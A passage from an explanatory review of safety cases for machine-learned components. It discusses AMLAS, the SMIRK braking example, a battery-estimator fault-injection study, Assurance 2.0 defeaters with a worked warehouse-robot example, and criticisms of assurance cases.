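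Paterson and colleagues also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. AMLAS focuses on components trained in advance on labelled data, and a separate extension covers reinforcement learning.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is one of the most complete public examples of a safety case for a learned component. Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian on a rural road. They produced all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribed at the time, and published the complete safety case.

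SMIRK assists a driver who is still in charge of the car, so braking for no reason adds a hazard. An assessor of such a system should examine the limit on false braking at least as closely as the limit on missed pedestrians, and ask whether drivers might pay less attention because they rely on the system.

The case shows that a small research team can carry out the whole method and open the result to inspection. According to Paterson and colleagues, Borg's team stressed context, safety requirements and repeating the stages, combined with further evaluation in simulation.

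The demonstration ran in a commercial simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The "safe" in the title therefore applies only to simulated roads. A carmaker reusing the argument would have to show that real cameras, weather and pedestrians do not invalidate it, and would need new evidence for nearly every claim about data and testing.

### A battery estimator under ISO/PAS 8800

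*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, examines a component with a simpler input, a neural network that estimates how full a car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. The study applies ISO 26262 to the conventional parts and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. The most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, which the paper links to gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

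Their design surrounds the network with a "safety cage", a conventional monitor that reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The researchers add that the monitor can take over all the safety requirements only if it can intervene however the network fails. Otherwise, some of them still apply to the network.

They then went through the failure types that ISO 26262 lists for sensors, such as a reading that drifts or gets stuck. The network still has to handle some of these, so the developers have to show that it detects abnormal behaviour in operation, that test patterns reveal stuck or shifted values, and that it handles readings outside the valid range.

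The researchers took a network that others had trained on six discharge cycles. The computer stores each input as 64 binary digits (bits). They forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge and measured how much the network's estimates changed. They left out the first two bits of each input because forcing them could have crashed the program. Testing the other 62 bits of three inputs at both values gave 372 faults.

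Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature faults. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data most but affected the estimates least, so the size of an input fault does not reliably predict its effect.

Some faults also cause no errors at first. With the eleventh bit of the voltage stuck at 1, errors appeared only below about 44% charge, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed them. The program scales voltages to between 0 and 1. The eleventh bit of 0.8 is already 1, so the fault doesn't change that value, but it turns 0.4 into 1.6.

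The results help engineers decide which faults a monitor must catch. A simple range check would catch the value of 1.6, but it would miss a fault that forces one of the leading bits to 0, because the voltage would then look almost zero, which is still within the range.

The experiment is incomplete as evidence for a safety case. The researchers compared the disturbed estimates with the network's own undisturbed estimates, which may themselves be wrong. They set no maximum acceptable error. They used only discharge data at room temperature, although overcharging happens while the battery is charging. They considered the results illustrative for charging too, because a wrong estimate at the end of a discharge can carry over into the next charge.

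They also left the monitor's effectiveness to future work, so its central claim has no evidence yet. An assessor should ask whether the monitor and the network receive the same voltage reading. If they do, one faulty sensor could make both wrong, and voltage was the input that caused the largest errors.

### How a reviewer attacks a case

The battery example shows how a single question can weaken a well-documented case. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes such questions part of the method. Developers must search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false or inadequately supported, and record them in the case. They can also build a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion.

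*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its support. Suppose the claim is that a robot stops in time. If the robot hits a test dummy, that rebuts the claim. If the test used a newer scanner than the one on the robot, that undercuts the claim, although the installed scanner may work well.

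Assurance 2.0 builds arguments from five kinds of step, and a reviewer can question each of them:

| Kind of step | In the robot's case | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Make a vague claim specific | "Acceptably safe" becomes at most one collision in 50 years. | Could a pallet fall on someone when the robot brakes? |
| Replace a claim with an equivalent one | One collision in 50 years becomes one per million encounters. | Who counted the 20,000 encounters a year? |
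| Split a claim into parts | Collisions come from the brakes, or from the component and scanner together. | Can the robot hit someone while reversing? |
| Calculate | The developers multiply the failure rates of the component and scanner. | Does a false signal change how well the scanner works? |
| Bring in evidence | The test report supports the limit of 1 in 1,250. | Is the tested model the one on the robot? |

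The answer to the fourth question can show that the safety argument fails. Suppose the robot approaches people at one metre per second and speeds up to two when the component reports "giving way". The scanner starts the brakes when someone is within one metre. If the brakes slow the robot by one metre per second every second, it needs half a metre to stop from the lower speed but two metres from the higher one. After a false signal, it would still be moving at 1.4 metres per second when it reached the person.

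The developers measured the scanner's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at the lower speed. After a false signal, the scanner would detect the person, but the robot would still hit them unless they jumped aside. A component exactly at its limit gives 16 false signals a year, so the robots could hit up to 16 people a year instead of one every 50 years. The report on the 3,744 encounters is still correct, but the multiplication is wrong because it treats the scanner's failure rate as independent of the component.

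The developers could repair the case by having the scanner's own controller limit the robot to one metre per second whenever anyone is within three metres, whatever the component reports. This gives the robot room to slow down before the person comes within one metre. They then add a claim that the scanner stops the robot after a false signal. To support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, they can force a false signal in each of 2,995 independent approaches to a dummy and require that none ends in a collision. They keep the defeater and this answer in the record so that nobody later removes the speed limit to save time.

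A second, smaller defeater is that 95% confidence in both limits together requires 97.5% confidence in each, as with the separate tests in good and poor light. That takes 4,610 encounters for the component and 3,688 approaches for the scanner. The claim about the brakes would also need a share of the remaining 5% doubt.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, developers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt before the top claim has support. They should deal with the most significant defeaters first and have a way to add new ones that emerge in operation. An accepted doubt needs a reason and a limit. For example, if nobody knows how the camera will age, the company could accept that doubt for one year and then repeat the test.

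*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applied Assurance 2.0 to a system from the British company Wayve, in which one neural network performs the whole driving task. The framework splits development into three phases and 15 activities, from gathering requirements to updating vehicles in the field. For each activity, it covers people, machines, methods, materials and the organisation, and how well someone has checked each of these. This produces at least 150 smaller cases.

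This grid helps developers notice missing documents, but its three worked examples list only claims and evidence, with no defeaters. For the claim that suitable people planned the tests, the evidence is their CVs, backed by a report that checks their qualifications. A developer who follows these examples can build a thorough case without looking for reasons it might be wrong. For instance, a robot developer could fill in all 150 parts and still not notice that the scanner reacts too late at the higher speed. The paper acknowledges that its qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence.

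### When nobody can define the right answer

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and derived four reusable patterns for AI safety cases. The patterns cover systems whose risks emerge during testing, systems that change after release, decisions based on several thresholds, and components that lack ground truth, meaning an agreed correct output against which to count errors.

A safety argument can claim that the system is at least as safe as the process it replaces, instead of claiming that it is safe. Developers compare how consistent the two are, how well they perform on controlled tasks, and how they respond when people or other AI systems try to make them fail. The developers also have to justify their choice of comparison.

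Lee and colleagues applied part of this pattern to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process performs at least as well as the old one.

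The pattern is reasonable, but the example is weak evidence for it. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than one bid, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.5 percentage points better to 3 points worse. The permitted margin is 5 points. If that margin applies to the difference between the two processes, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and the AI would still count as no worse. Lee and colleagues also apply the margin to the AI's own rate of 2.8%, which is a different test. An assessor should make the developers choose one test before they see the results.

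Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, just as a labeller and the robot's AI component can make the same mistake about a worker who is reading his phone.

Developers can sometimes get a ground truth by changing the question. The robot's developers could record whether the person entered the robot's path in the next five seconds, which people can judge from video much more reliably than the original question. The comparison pattern is better suited to cases where no such outcome exists, and only if the existing process is acceptably safe.

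### Criticisms of assurance cases

The usual criticism of safety cases is that they are prone to confirmation bias. Developers who want to sell a product write the case to show that it is safe, and tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. *A Scalable Framework*, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, notes that teams sometimes draw GSN diagrams to document decisions they have already made. Such a diagram may look convincing without having influenced the design.

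Searching for defeaters is useful in principle, but developers may list only the objections they know how to refute. Independent reviewers should therefore write down their own defeaters before reading the developers' list. They also need enough authority to delay the release, because a company can easily ignore objections that have no consequences.

Finding the time and people for a review is a harder problem. If a reviewer needs half a day for each of the 150 parts in the self-driving framework, one complete review takes 75 working days, and the reviewer has to repeat some of it whenever the developers retrain the network. A small robot maker may also struggle to hire one of the few people who know both safety engineering and data science.

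Software can do some of this work. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes analysing assurance cases with a logic program. Such a tool might find two claims that contradict each other, but it can't detect that a label is wrong or a scanner reacts too late unless someone has entered that information. Matching the effort to the risk is a more practical way to reduce the work. A slow robot with a separate walkway needs a much shorter case than one that drives towards people and relies on a camera.

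There is also little evidence that assurance cases make products safer. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but only as some evidence that the method is applicable. Such studies show that teams can write a case. To show that cases prevent accidents, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without assurance cases, or plant known faults in several designs and count how many the reviewers find. The second study is feasible even where accidents are rare.

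Someone has to decide whether to release the product even if there is no safety case. Writing the argument down lets others find a mistake in that decision, as with the stopping distance. This is a better defence of safety cases than the fact that industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control have long required them. That record is encouraging, but those industries also have strict regulators, trained staff and conservative designs, so we can't tell how much the safety cases contributed.

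### What an assessor should refuse to accept

A safety case for a learned component will always contain some doubt, so an assessor who accepted no uncertainty could never approve one. But some gaps leave the top claim unsupported, and other evidence cannot make up for them.

| What the developers offer | Why the assessor should refuse it | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold with no link to a risk acceptance criterion | The component can pass and still cause too many injuries. | The calculation from the criterion to the threshold |
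| A statement that the product follows a framework and is therefore safe | The framework may set no limit on risk. | Evidence for this product and this use |
| An error rate from a balanced or deliberately difficult dataset | The rate does not apply to real use. | A random sample from the operating conditions |
| Results from an earlier model or a different computer | Retraining or conversion may have introduced new errors. | New tests on the installed version |
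| Credit for a monitor that nobody has tested | The monitor may miss the errors that matter. | Its measured detection rate, and tests for shared causes of failure |
| "No worse than people", with a margin chosen after the test | The margin may hide a real deterioration. | A margin fixed in advance and justified by the possible harm |
| One confidence figure for the whole case | It can hide a weak step among strong ones. | The doubts about each important step |
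| A defeater marked "resolved" without evidence | The objection may still be true. | A refutation, or a named person who accepts the doubt and gives reasons |

The row on the single confidence figure follows Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue that confidence in a case cannot be reduced to one measurement.

Refusing a safety case means only that the developers have not yet shown the component to be safe enough, not that it is dangerous. The assessor should state which claim lacks support and what evidence would change the decision. If the developers can't provide that evidence at a reasonable cost, they can offer a narrower claim, such as that the robot is acceptably safe at one metre per second in well-lit aisles.
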